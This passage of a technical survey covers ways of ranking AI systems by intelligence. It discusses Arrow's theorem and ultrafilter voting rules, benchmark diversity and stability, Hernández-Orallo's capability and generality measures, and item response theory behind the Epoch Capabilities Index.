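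The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that other voting rules have related problems. He considered rules that turn any combination of individual rankings of three or more candidates into one group ranking without cycles. Such a rule satisfies unanimity if the group prefers one candidate to another whenever every voter does, and independence if the group's ranking of two candidates depends only on how the voters rank those two. Arrow's theorem states that with finitely many voters, the only rules with both properties are dictatorships, in which one voter's preferences always prevail.

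The cycle above shows how a dictator emerges. Any group ranking without a cycle must contradict the majority on at least one pair. Suppose it ranks P above R, as only environment 1 does. By independence, it must then rank P above R whenever environment 1 does and the other two rank R above P.

Now suppose that environment 1 changes its ranking to P, R, Q, while environments 2 and 3 both put R first. All three prefer R to Q, so the group does too. The group also ranks P above R, as before, so it must rank P above Q. This holds however environments 2 and 3 rank P and Q relative to each other. Environment 1 can therefore put P above Q without any support, and similar steps extend its power to every other pair. (If the group ranking contains ties, the proof is longer, but the conclusion is the same.)

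Arrow's theorem does not apply to universal intelligence because the measure uses how much one agent outscores another in each environment, as well as which one scores higher. This requires assuming that a unit of reward in one environment is comparable with a unit in another. Alexander wanted to use only which agent scores higher, so he had to avoid the theorem another way.

### Infinitely many voters

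Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters, but there are infinitely many environments. Alexander uses a result from 1972 by Kirman and Sondermann, who showed that when there are infinitely many voters, some non-dictatorial rules satisfy unanimity and independence. Each of these rules corresponds to an ultrafilter, a collection of sets of voters that one can think of as the winning sets. An ultrafilter has four properties:

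- The empty set is not a winning set.
- Adding voters to a winning set produces another winning set.
- If a set of voters is not a winning set, then all the remaining voters together form one.
- The voters that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.

Alexander and Pedersen (2021) acknowledge in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* that the last property is strange for an ordinary election. Two majorities of 51% may have only 2% of the voters in common. But this property makes the comparison transitive. Suppose agent P outperforms Q in one winning set of environments and Q outperforms R in another. Then P outperforms R in every environment that belongs to both sets. These shared environments also form a winning set, so P ranks above R.

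With three environments, the same property creates a dictator. If {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both winning sets, then so is their overlap, {1}, so environment 1 decides every election by itself. More generally, with any finite number of environments, the overlap of all the winning sets is a single environment.

With infinitely many voters, the winning sets may have no voter in common. If the environments are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the winning sets can include, for every n, the set of all environments from number n onwards. Any finite number of these sets have environments in common, but no environment belongs to all of them. An ultrafilter in which no single voter forms a winning set is called free, and it corresponds to a voting rule without a dictator.

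Free ultrafilters exist, but it is provably impossible to exhibit one. The third property requires either the even-numbered environments or the odd-numbered ones to form a winning set, but the definition doesn't determine which. If the even-numbered ones win, then either the multiples of 4 or the remaining even numbers must also win. An ultrafilter must include one side of every possible division of the environments, and all these choices have to be consistent. For any two agents, Alexander's rule therefore implies that one is more intelligent or that they are equal, but often nobody can say which.

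Testing doesn't help either, because no finite set of environments is a winning set under a free ultrafilter. If each environment appears only once on the list, results from any finite number of them have no effect on the ranking. Universal intelligence, by contrast, uses weights that add up to at most 1, so some finite set of environments carries nearly all the weight. Alexander objects that this favours agents that do well in simple environments, but his own rule lets an agent fail in any finite number of simple environments without losing its rank.

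His rule also gives less credit for improvements than universal intelligence does. An agent that outperforms another in every environment always ranks higher. But an agent that does better in only some environments, and equally well in the rest, ranks higher only if the environments where it does better form a winning set. Otherwise the two agents tie.

### Teams and quitters

Alexander accepts such an abstract rule because he can prove general theorems about it. One is about teams of two agents. The team of A and B waits for the first observation, which is a number, then acts as A if the number is even and as B if it is odd. Alexander proved that if A is more intelligent than A′, and B is more intelligent than B′, then the team of A and B is more intelligent than the team of A′ and B′.

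Average reward doesn't have this property. Suppose there are two environments, and the first observation is even in one and odd in the other. A earns 4 in the even environment and 9 in the odd one, B earns the reverse, and A′ and B′ each earn 5 in both. A and B both average 6.5, compared with 5 for A′ and B′. But the team of A and B uses A in the even environment and B in the odd one, so it earns 4 in both, while the team of A′ and B′ earns 5.

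Alexander's theorem holds because only one of the two kinds of environment affects the comparison. Either the environments with an even first observation form a winning set or those with an odd one do. If the even ones do, the team of A and B ties with A and the team of A′ and B′ ties with A′, so the teams compare the same way A and A′ do.

Alexander proved more generally that a team of this kind always ties with one of its members. This is a serious limitation for a measure of improvement. If A is excellent in even environments and useless in odd ones, and B is the reverse, their team is excellent in both, yet the rule ranks it no higher than its better member. Alexander suggests that his comparisons may be too monolithic to capture real-world intelligence.

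Another theorem concerns agents that stop trying once their total reward reaches some target. If environments never give negative rewards, and give nothing to an agent that skips its turn, then an agent is always at least as intelligent as a version of itself that quits. The proof fails if environments can give negative rewards, because a quitter may avoid later losses. Alexander concludes that the comparison between the two agents should then depend on how averse to risk we are.

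### Objections to the election

Alexander responds to the objection that some kinds of intelligence are not comparable. He answers that his proposal is a family of comparisons, one for each choice of environments and ultrafilter, and that different choices may measure different types of intelligence. One agent can rank above another under one choice and below it under a different choice.

This answer makes the ranking depend heavily on the choice of ultrafilter. Suppose the environments include all computable ones that meet Alexander's conditions. For any two agents that behave differently in one of them, Leike and Hutter's construction can be adapted to give infinitely many environments that favour the first agent and infinitely many that favour the second. There are infinitely many because any observations can follow the decisive reward, and each continuation gives a different environment.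 Every infinite set of environments is a winning set under some free ultrafilter, so some free ultrafilters rank the first agent higher and others the second.

This resembles the case of incomparable capability vectors, where each system wins under some choice of weights. But a developer can write down and defend a set of weights, whereas nobody can write down a free ultrafilter. Alexander sees some merit in this limitation because it partly vindicates scholars who believe that intelligence cannot be defined, while still allowing theorems about it.

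Other critics may question the use of infinitely many environments, most of which could never exist. Alexander compares this to the infinite memory of a Turing machine, a useful simplification in the standard mathematical model of a computer. He also gives the example of a chess champion on the sinking Titanic. The champion will almost certainly never play again, but one can still count chess ability as part of the champion's intelligence.

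The comparison may also depend on how one formalises agents and environments. Alexander and Pedersen studied four versions of the framework that differ in whether agents and environments can behave randomly. They defined a kind of translation between versions that preserves comparisons based on ultrafilters, and proved that when rewards are whole numbers, no two of the four versions can be translated into each other this way.

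### Elections with finitely many tasks

Real benchmarks have a finite number of tasks, so Arrow's theorem applies to any benchmark that combines only rankings. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) treats tasks as voters and models as candidates. It distinguishes cardinal benchmarks, which average scores, from ordinal benchmarks, which combine rankings. Ordinal benchmarks often rank models by win rate, the probability that a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

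A win rate violates independence because it depends on which other models are compared. In Zhang and Hardt's example, two of three models are tied for first place after nine tasks. A fourth model is then added, which loses to one of the leaders on all nine tasks but to the other on only six. This breaks the tie, although the original three models rank the same as before on every task. If a self-improving program ranked its archived versions by win rate, adding a new version could likewise change the order of two old ones.

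Cardinal benchmarks have a different weakness. Replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones shrinks the differences between models' scores on that task without changing the models' expected order. This can change which model has the higher average across tasks, as in the earlier example with the replaced programming test.

Zhang and Hardt measured how much such irrelevant changes could alter the rankings on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal existing benchmarks. They also measured each benchmark's diversity, which is how much the models' order varied from task to task. The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. None achieved a better trade-off between diversity and stability than a straight line between a benchmark that repeats one task, which is perfectly stable but has no diversity, and one that ranks models at random.

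Dominance helps explain the trade-off. If one model beats another on every task, it also beats every rival that the other beats, so adding models cannot reverse their order. Shrinking the score differences on some tasks cannot reverse it either. Only incomparable pairs, in which each model beats the other on some task, can switch places, and there are more of them when tasks disagree.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined how often voting fails in practice. It used results for 22 older language models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and treated metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length as the voters. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. This is the same cycle as the one between P, Q and R. A search through combinations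 of models and metrics found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Cycles were nevertheless uncommon. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

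Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but metrics may never produce the combinations that cause trouble. For example, the models might fit along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. The line might run from small, fast models to large, accurate ones. With an odd number of metrics, majority voting then always gives a consistent ranking. The cycle between P, Q and R cannot occur on such a line, because each of the three agents comes last in one environment, and the middle one of three on a line can never come last.

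If majority voting doesn't produce a full ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend looking for one model that beats every other. If there is none, they report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tasks. Voting produced a consistent ranking on 40 datasets and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the group left out at least one model.

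Leaderboards based on people's votes face a similar problem, because users want different things. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that such leaderboards force these varied preferences into a single ranking. They start from an existing alternative, the maximal lottery, which selects a model at random, with probabilities set so that no rival would beat the selected model more than half the time on average. In the cycle between P, Q and R, each would have a probability of one third. Because these lotteries can favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or for some groups of users, Khalaf and colleagues developed a more robust version, which identifies a stable set of top models.

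*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers users who try only the top few models on a leaderboard, and applies the principle that those models should fairly represent large groups with similar preferences. Both proposals can show that a new version of a model belongs among the best, but if the old version belongs there too, membership alone doesn't show which is better.

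## Hernández-Orallo's separation of capability from generality

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) arranges tasks by difficulty and measures an agent's capability and generality separately. Universal intelligence, by contrast, gives the most weight to environments with short programs, whether or not they are difficult. Capability is how much of the difficulty scale the agent's successes cover in total. Generality is how close the agent comes to succeeding on every task up to some difficulty and failing every harder one. A savant may therefore be very capable without being general. An assistant that can do any simple task but nothing harder has high generality and low capability.

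### Measuring one agent at a time

Psychologists usually study generality through the g factor, the single underlying quantity that Spearman proposed to explain why scores on different tests correlate positively. The strength of g describes a population, so a group can show strong correlations even if a few of its members are extreme specialists. The strength of g also depends on which agents are in the group. Adding many copies of a program that solves only one kind of hard problem makes the other agents look unusual.

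Scores on different tests can correlate strongly even when the agents aren't general. In *I.G*, an early statement of the approach, Hernández-Orallo (2018) pointed out that adding different amounts of random error to copies of a perfect agent would produce a perfect g factor. The agents might succeed on 30%, 60% and 90% of every test, with none of them reliable on the easiest items.

A developer who wants to know whether a program has become more general needs a measure that applies to that program alone. One candidate is the variance of its scores across tasks, but this depends on how the tester groups the items. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of two agents that each solve 15 of 24 items, arranged as six tasks of four items. The first agent's scores on the six tasks have a variance of 0.016. The second agent solves nothing in two of the tasks, and its variance is 0.203,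 so the first looks more general. But when the same items are sorted into four subject areas, the first agent fails every item in one of them. Without any grouping, each item is either right or wrong, and the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of items solved, so it is the same for both agents.

Difficulty explains the pattern better. The second agent solves the easy items consistently, but its success falls sharply as the items get harder. The first does about equally well at every level of difficulty.

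### From a difficulty scale to capability and spread

The measures start with a difficulty function, which gives each task a number h. This number can come from a property of the task, such as how distorted an image is, or from other agents' results. ψ(h) is the agent's average success, from 0 to 1, on tasks of difficulty h. The graph of ψ against h is called the agent characteristic curve.

Capability is the area under this curve:

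Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

Capability has the same units as difficulty. Each stretch of the difficulty scale counts equally, however many test items fall in it, so testers cannot raise an agent's capability by adding more easy items, as they could with an average score. Unlike the ability that item response theory estimates, capability is calculated directly from the results, without fitting a model.

The next step is the average difficulty of the agent's successes:

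H = (1/Ψ) ∫ h ψ(h) dh.

If an agent solves everything up to Ψ and nothing harder, its successes are spread evenly from 0 to Ψ, so H is exactly half of Ψ. With the same capability but some successes at higher levels, H is larger. Spread measures the excess:

S = √(Ψ(2H − Ψ)).

Generality is 1/S, which is infinite for an agent with no spread.

If the curve never rises, spread can be interpreted as the standard deviation of a cutoff that varies from one attempt to the next, where the agent solves everything below the cutoff and nothing above it. Then ψ(h) is the probability that the cutoff is above h, and capability is the average cutoff. Hernández-Orallo proves the result for spread when the cutoffs have a normal distribution, but the same calculation works for any distribution.

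The table below compares four agents on difficulties from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Solves | Capability Ψ | Average difficulty H | Spread S | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Everything up to 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 60% at every level | 6 | 5 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Z | Everything up to 7 | 7 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 |
| W | Everything above 4, nothing below | 6 | 7 | 6.9 | −1 |

The last column uses a version of generality that makes it possible to compare different difficulty scales. It is 1 for an agent that solves everything up to its capability, 0 for one whose success doesn't depend on difficulty, and −1 for one that solves only the hardest tasks. On a scale from 0 to q, it works out as the square root of |q − 2H|/(q − Ψ), with a minus sign if H is more than q/2. (The published formula takes the square root of a number that is negative for any agent with H below q/2. Moving the sign outside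 the root gives the intended range.)

X and Y have the same capability, but the tasks X succeeds at have an average difficulty of 3, while Y's average 5. If difficulty reflects the effort a task takes, X achieves as much as Y with less effort. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore argue that limited resources favour general agents when all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarding.

A flat curve like Y's can mean either that the agent is specialised and always fails the same 40% of tasks, or that it is unreliable and fails at random. To separate the two, Hernández-Orallo counts a task as solved if the agent's expected success on it passes a threshold, such as 70%.

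### When higher capability guarantees dominance

Z dominates X, because it solves everything X solves and also the tasks of difficulty between 6 and 7. It doesn't dominate Y, because Y solves 60% of the tasks of difficulty between 7 and 10 and Z solves none of them. But Z's capability is one unit higher than X's and one unit higher than Y's, so capability alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe a property they call agent transitivity. If two agents have maximum generality on the same difficulty scale, the one with higher capability solves every task that the other solves. This follows because an agent with maximum generality solves exactly the tasks with difficulty up to its capability, so an agent with capability 7 solves every task that an agent with capability 6 solves. For such agents, a single number ranks every pair in agreement with dominance,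 and nobody has to choose weights for different kinds of task.

This does not make incomparable systems comparable. Two programs can both have maximum generality on some common scale exactly when one solves everything the other solves. If one does, a scale that ranks the shared tasks as easiest and the tasks neither solves as hardest gives both maximum generality. If instead each solves a task that the other fails, no scale can do so, because each of those two tasks would have to be easier than the other.

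The property is useful because the scale can be fixed in advance. If the old version of a program solves everything up to level 6 and the new one solves everything up to level 7, the new version dominates the old one on these tasks, even if the developer tested them on different samples. However, a finite sample can only suggest that a version solves everything up to some level. Hernández-Orallo notes that practical tests generally don't have this structure, which psychologists call a Guttman scale. Arithmetic comes close, since people who can multiply can nearly always add.

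When generality is less than perfect, a new version can do better at every level of difficulty and still fail tasks that the old version solved. If its success rate rises from 60% to 80% at every level, the 20% of tasks it fails could all be tasks that the old version solved, which would be a third of the old version's successes. The curves alone rule out any loss only if the new version solves every task at each level where the old one solved any.

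A small spread limits how much of the old version's ability the new version can lose. Suppose the old version's success rate falls in a straight line from 100% at difficulty 4 to zero at difficulty 8, and the new version's falls from 100% at 5 to zero at 9. Capability rises from 6 to 7, and the spread is about 1.15 for both. At difficulty 6.5, the old version solves 37.5% of tasks and the new one fails 37.5%, and these could be the same tasks. Over the whole scale, up to 0.56 units of the old version's capability could be lost despite the net gain of 1. If the curve had moved by 4 units instead, the sloping parts would not overlap and no task could be lost.

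Generality can fall when a program improves. Suppose X still solves every task it could before and now also solves half the tasks between 6 and 8. The new version dominates the old one, but its spread rises from 0 to 1. In general, additional successes increase an agent's spread if they are at difficulties above its capability and reduce it if they are below. A rule that rejected every revision that lowered generality would therefore reject some revisions that lose no successes. Generality is better used to check whether a comparison of capabilities can be trusted.

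### The experiments

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measures to people, animals and programs.

| Test | Subjects | Mean normalised generality | Its correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | 0.28 | 0.16 |
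| Iris flowers, difficulty from neighbours | 419 classifiers | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Iris flowers, difficulty from tree depth | 419 classifiers | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Atari games, compared with a human score | 23 programs | 0.88 | −0.01 |
| Atari games, ranks | 23 programs, 1 human reference | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Other video games, ranks | 23 programs | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Physical cognition, ranks | 53 orangutans | 0.74 | 0.13 |
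| Primate test battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | 0.91 | 0.14 |

In the maze study, each person tried to collect as many dots as possible in each of 23 mazes. About 13% of participants had negative generality, meaning they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. They may have relied on habits, such as staying near the middle, that suit only some mazes. No single factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the results, so an analysis of the population would find no sign of general ability. But the measures for individuals show that some participants were very general.

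The letter-series test consisted of filling in missing letters in 35 sequences. Levin's Kt measured the difficulty of each sequence by combining the length of a program that produces it with the logarithm of that program's running time. Two of the programs that took the test looked for arithmetic progressions. They reached high capability but were less general than most people, because they solved hard sequences of that type and failed simpler ones of other types. MagicHaskeller, a system for writing programs that was not designed for letter series, scored near the middle of the human range on both capability and generality.

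In the object-recognition test, subjects saw a distorted image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People had the highest capability and the highest generality. On the easiest images, accuracy was always above 60% for people and macaques, but not for any of the networks. The correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality is weak evidence of a general connection, because it comes from only eight groups of subjects. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that the narrow range of difficulties may have produced the correlation.

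The rats had to distinguish a new odour from up to 71 odours they had already smelled. Researchers often score this test by the number of correct choices in a row, which assumes that a rat performs well until its memory is full and then fails. But the rats' curves were nearly flat. Their success fell slightly even well before any such point and kept falling after it, which casts doubt on a fixed memory capacity.

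The last five rows of the table had no independent measure of difficulty, so Hernández-Orallo and colleagues derived one from the results. One method turns each game into several pass-or-fail tasks, such as beating a tenth of the other players, then two tenths, and so on. Passing a high threshold in a game guarantees passing the lower ones, which tends to raise generality. This may partly explain why the generality values in these rows are all above 0.7, while those for the first four tests are between 0.28 and 0.54.

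They also analysed two computer chess championships, using each opponent's final score as the difficulty of beating it. The summary table gives a mean generality of 0.73 for 2005 and 0.41 for 2015, but the text says that generality was higher in 2015. The 2015 figures are identical to those for the letter series, so they may be a copying error.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman split test results by ability and found that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal one. Psychologists call this pattern Spearman's law of diminishing returns. If it held for programs, more capable programs would tend to be more specialised, and each rise in capability would be more likely than the last to hide losses.

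The law is disputed even for people, and *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) reviews the objections. One is that able people solve ordinary test items mechanically, without drawing on general intelligence. When Fogarty and Stankov gave harder problems to the abler group in a 1995 experiment, the effect reversed. Another objection is that scores often vary less in the abler group, which by itself lowers correlations.

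Hernández-Orallo looked for the pattern in 23 programs from a 2015 video-game competition, which had played 49 games at five levels each. Across the 245 combinations of game and level, the average correlation was only 0.106. It did not consistently fall from weaker to stronger groups of programs. When he matched groups to tasks by difficulty, it rose slightly in some groupings.

His second experiment used 400 randomly generated programs, each acting in 256 simple worlds. In each world, a row of cells changed from step to step according to a fixed rule, and the program could alter the cells near it. The average correlation was 0.125, but every world had the same goal, which was to have 1s in the neighbouring cells. When he reversed the goal half the time and let a population of 256 programs see their rewards, the correlation fell to 0.004. With difficulty matched to ability, more able groups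 again showed slightly higher correlations. Hernández-Orallo suggests that AI may follow the opposite law, with generality increasing as ability rises, but says two experiments with such weak agents cannot establish it.

The 2021 paper tests a related claim about individuals, that more capable agents have lower generality. The only substantial negative correlation is the −0.32 for the iris classifiers, and it disappears with the other measure of difficulty. Most of the others are close to zero or moderately positive. The results don't support a law of diminishing returns in this form. But they compare different agents at one time, and successive versions of one program could behave differently. Krakauer's provisional finding that the leading component explains less of the variance among newer language models is closer to Spearman's original law.

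### Results depend on the difficulty scale

In the iris study, the choice of difficulty measure changed which classifiers ranked as most capable and most general. The study's 419 classifiers used four measurements of each flower to assign 150 flowers to three species. One difficulty measure was the share of a flower's ten nearest neighbours that belonged to a different species. The other was the number of questions a decision tree needed to classify the flower. By the first measure, the most capable classifier was a neural network and the most general was a decision tree with simple statistical models at the ends of its branches. By the second, the most capable was a linear discriminant, which separates species with straight boundaries, and the most general was a support vector machine. Replacing the neural network with the linear discriminant would therefore count as a loss of capability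 by the first measure and a gain by the second, even though the choice of measure does not affect how either classifier labels the flowers.

Even if everyone agrees on the order of difficulty, the units can change a ranking. Suppose an agent solves 65% of tasks at every level from 0 to 10. Its capability is 6.5, and X's is 6. If the tester rescales difficulty from h to log₂(1 + h), the agent's capability becomes 2.25 and X's becomes 2.81, so X is ahead. Comparing capabilities therefore generally requires at least an interval scale of difficulty, but an ordinal scale is enough for two agents with maximum generality. If one solves everything up to 6 and the other everything up to 7, the second has the higher capability on any scale that preserves the order.

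Generality loses its meaning if anyone can change how tasks are ranked by difficulty. For example, a chess program that cannot add has maximum generality on a scale that ranks chess as easier than arithmetic. The difficulty scale must therefore be independent of the agent's own results.

People's judgements are one possible source of difficulty ratings, but what is hard for people may be easy for a machine, and vice versa. In the 2019 study, the video games had levels numbered by their designers. Hernández-Orallo found a correlation of −0.03 between a game's level and the programs' average success, so the levels were useless as a measure of difficulty for those programs.

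Estimating difficulty from other agents' results avoids this problem but makes the measures depend on a population again. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest estimating difficulties from one population and then applying them to new individuals. Where possible, they prefer to derive difficulty from the task or from the resources needed to solve it. In *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, Hernández-Orallo (2018) defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, including the steps spent trying and checking candidates. This definition requires a threshold for acceptability but no test population.

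Such a definition gives all agents the same scale, but an agent that already has the right knowledge may find a task easy even if searching for a solution from scratch would take a long time. If the agent does well on tasks rated hard and badly on tasks rated easier, it gets a low generality score. That score is appropriate for detecting specialisation but misleading for predicting what the agent will do next.

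Low generality can therefore mean either that the agent is specialised or that the difficulty scale does not track what is difficult for it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat a population's average generality as a sign of how well the difficulty measure explains the population's behaviour, and for the rats they question the theory behind the measure. They acknowledge that much work remains on finding good difficulty measures, and recommend tests that range from tasks every agent can do to tasks none can do.

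### Curves for language models

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, adopt these curves for language models. They argue that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence, since a model that fails only trivial tasks can have the same average score as one that fails only the hardest.

However, their formula for spread differs from the one they cite. They integrate (h − H)²ψ(h) over all difficulties and take the square root. This gives a spread of 4.2 for agent X and 5.3 for agent Z, although neither has any gaps below its limit. Z therefore counts as less general than X because it can do more. Maximum generality no longer means solving everything up to a limit, and the guarantee of dominance no longer holds.

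Progress in language models may move these curves to the right, change their shape, or both. If a curve moves right by k units, and the system succeeds on all the easy tasks this adds, capability rises by k and spread stays the same. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds of change in *CurveShift*. They first looked at data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models on tasks rated by how long people take to complete them. Gains seemed to be shifting towards harder tasks, but a statistical model with a single rising ability largely reproduced this pattern. Earlier language models already solved most easy tasks, so later gains had to come on harder ones.

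They then studied 66 language models on 1,055 competitive programming problems that people had labelled easy, medium or hard. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems and used it to predict results on the hard ones. Models released from September 2024 onwards did better on the hard problems than predicted, by the equivalent of a rise in success from about 18% to 25%. So most of the progress moved the curve without changing its shape, and there was a smaller additional gain at the difficult end. If the hard problems lie above the models' capability, this additional gain increases spread, even though it is clearly an improvement.

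The difficulty labels remain a weak point. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) rated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models instead of human opinion. On six datasets, they found that training on only easy or only hard examples did not consistently improve results across the full range of difficulty. A program that trains itself on the problems it can already solve may therefore improve only part of its curve.

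*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) describes further sources of error. A memorised item looks easy for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, and a task may look hard only because its environment makes it unsolvable. The study also found that a method can predict agents' successes and failures well while estimating difficulty badly, so accurate predictions are not enough to validate a scale.

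Some tasks are difficult in more than one way. *Breakpoint* (2025) tests coding agents along two axes, the complexity of the code to be repaired and the difficulty of understanding how that code fits into the wider system. It compares the difficulties of the tasks that two models solved, on the reasoning that these should be similar if the better model solves everything the other does plus a few harder tasks throughout. This check is useful, but two models can solve tasks of similar difficulty without solving the same ones.

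With two axes, agent transitivity can fail even if every agent has a sharp limit on each. Suppose one agent solves every task with code complexity up to 8 and system difficulty up to 3, while another solves every task with code complexity up to 3 and system difficulty up to 8. Each solves tasks that the other fails, so they are incomparable. Ranking them on a single difficulty scale would require deciding how much code complexity is equivalent to a given system difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) keep 18 such scales separate and find that some language models' curves cross even on a single scale.

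## One latent ability scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Hernández-Orallo's measures need a scale of difficulty that doesn't come from the agent's own results. Item response theory removes that requirement by estimating difficulties and abilities together. The research group Epoch AI uses a version of this method to give each language model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which many people treat as a summary of progress in AI.

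### One ability and many items

The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, also known as the Rasch model. It gives each system an ability θ and each item a difficulty b. The probability that the system answers the item correctly is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty succeeds half the time. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply success on the item rises with ability:

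P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Suppose system A has an ability of 1 and system B an ability of 2.

| Item | Difficulty | Discrimination | A succeeds | B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 12% | 27% |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2% | 12% |

B's extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by e (about 2.7) on the first two items and by e² (about 7.4) on the third.

B has the better chance on all three items, and would on any other item with positive discrimination, because the probability of success then rises with θ. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states the general property that higher ability means a higher predicted probability of success on every item. The statistical model therefore assumes that the abler system dominates the less able one in expected scores, so fitting it cannot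 show whether one system really dominates another. When fitted to the results of two incomparable systems, it still gives each an ability, and it predicts that the system with the higher ability will do better even on the items where that system did worse.

Requiring discriminations to be positive rules out items that abler systems tend to fail. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) impose this requirement when they fit the two-parameter model to language models. They found that many items with low discrimination had the wrong answer marked as correct, which is a good reason to distrust such items. But an item can also discriminate poorly because it tests something that otherwise strong systems lack, and discarding it then removes evidence against there being a single ability.

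One can check the assumption by comparing the fitted model's predictions with the actual results. A single answer proves little, since there is a 9% chance that A gets the first item right and B gets it wrong, but over many items such accidents largely cancel. If a system keeps doing better than predicted on one kind of item and worse on another, this systematic misfit is a sign that one ability is not enough.

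Luo and colleagues looked for such patterns in the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two versions of Llama-3-70B, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about adjective order and Smaug did better on logical deductions about three objects.

But systematic misfit doesn't always reveal a separate ability. On questions that ask for the humorous misspelling of a name, two versions of Mistral 7B gave almost the same number of correct answers. One did about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better when it was C. This looks more like a tendency to choose certain letters than a difference in humour. When Luo and colleagues estimated such tendencies and left them out of the scores, two models whose totals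 differed by 14 answers moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

### Fitting systems and benchmarks together

Epoch's index applies the two-parameter formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. The expected score of a system on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

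C is the system's latent ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which serves as its discrimination parameter. A system with C equal to D scores 50%. If all the slopes are positive, a system with a higher C has a higher expected score on every benchmark.

The method can compare systems even though few of them take the same tests. Benchmarks become too easy within months or years, and developers stop using them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 language models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They started with equal abilities and difficulties, then adjusted all the values of C, D and α together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. If one system has taken an easy benchmark and a medium one, and another has taken the medium one and a hard one, their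 results on the medium benchmark help to place both systems and all three benchmarks on one scale.

The data do not determine the zero or the unit of this scale. Adding the same number to every C and D leaves all the predictions unchanged, as does doubling every C and D while halving every α. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1, which gave GPT-4 an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 an ability of 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These values are a convention, so their ratio does not mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

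According to its documentation, Epoch AI now combines 41 benchmarks in the index, and a system needs results on at least four of them to get a score. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer way of fitting the index that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between systems.

Nobody sets the weights of the benchmarks by hand, but the fitting procedure implies some. In the original version, with difficulties and slopes held fixed, a small rise in a system's score on one benchmark raises C in proportion to

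α p(1 − p),

where p is the score that the curve predicts. If two benchmarks have the same slope, one on which a system scores about 50% has a weight of 0.25, and one on which it scores about 88% has a weight of 0.11. These weights are positive, so if two systems have taken the same benchmarks and one scores higher on all of them, it gets the higher C. In that respect the index behaves like the weighted averages discussed earlier, except that the weights change as a system improves.

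The weights also depend on how testers package the questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. New results can also change the estimated difficulties and slopes, so Epoch acknowledges that a system's score may shift slightly even when nobody has tested it again. If two versions of a program are incomparable and have similar scores, adding results for a third system could change their order, as it can in a ranking by win rate.

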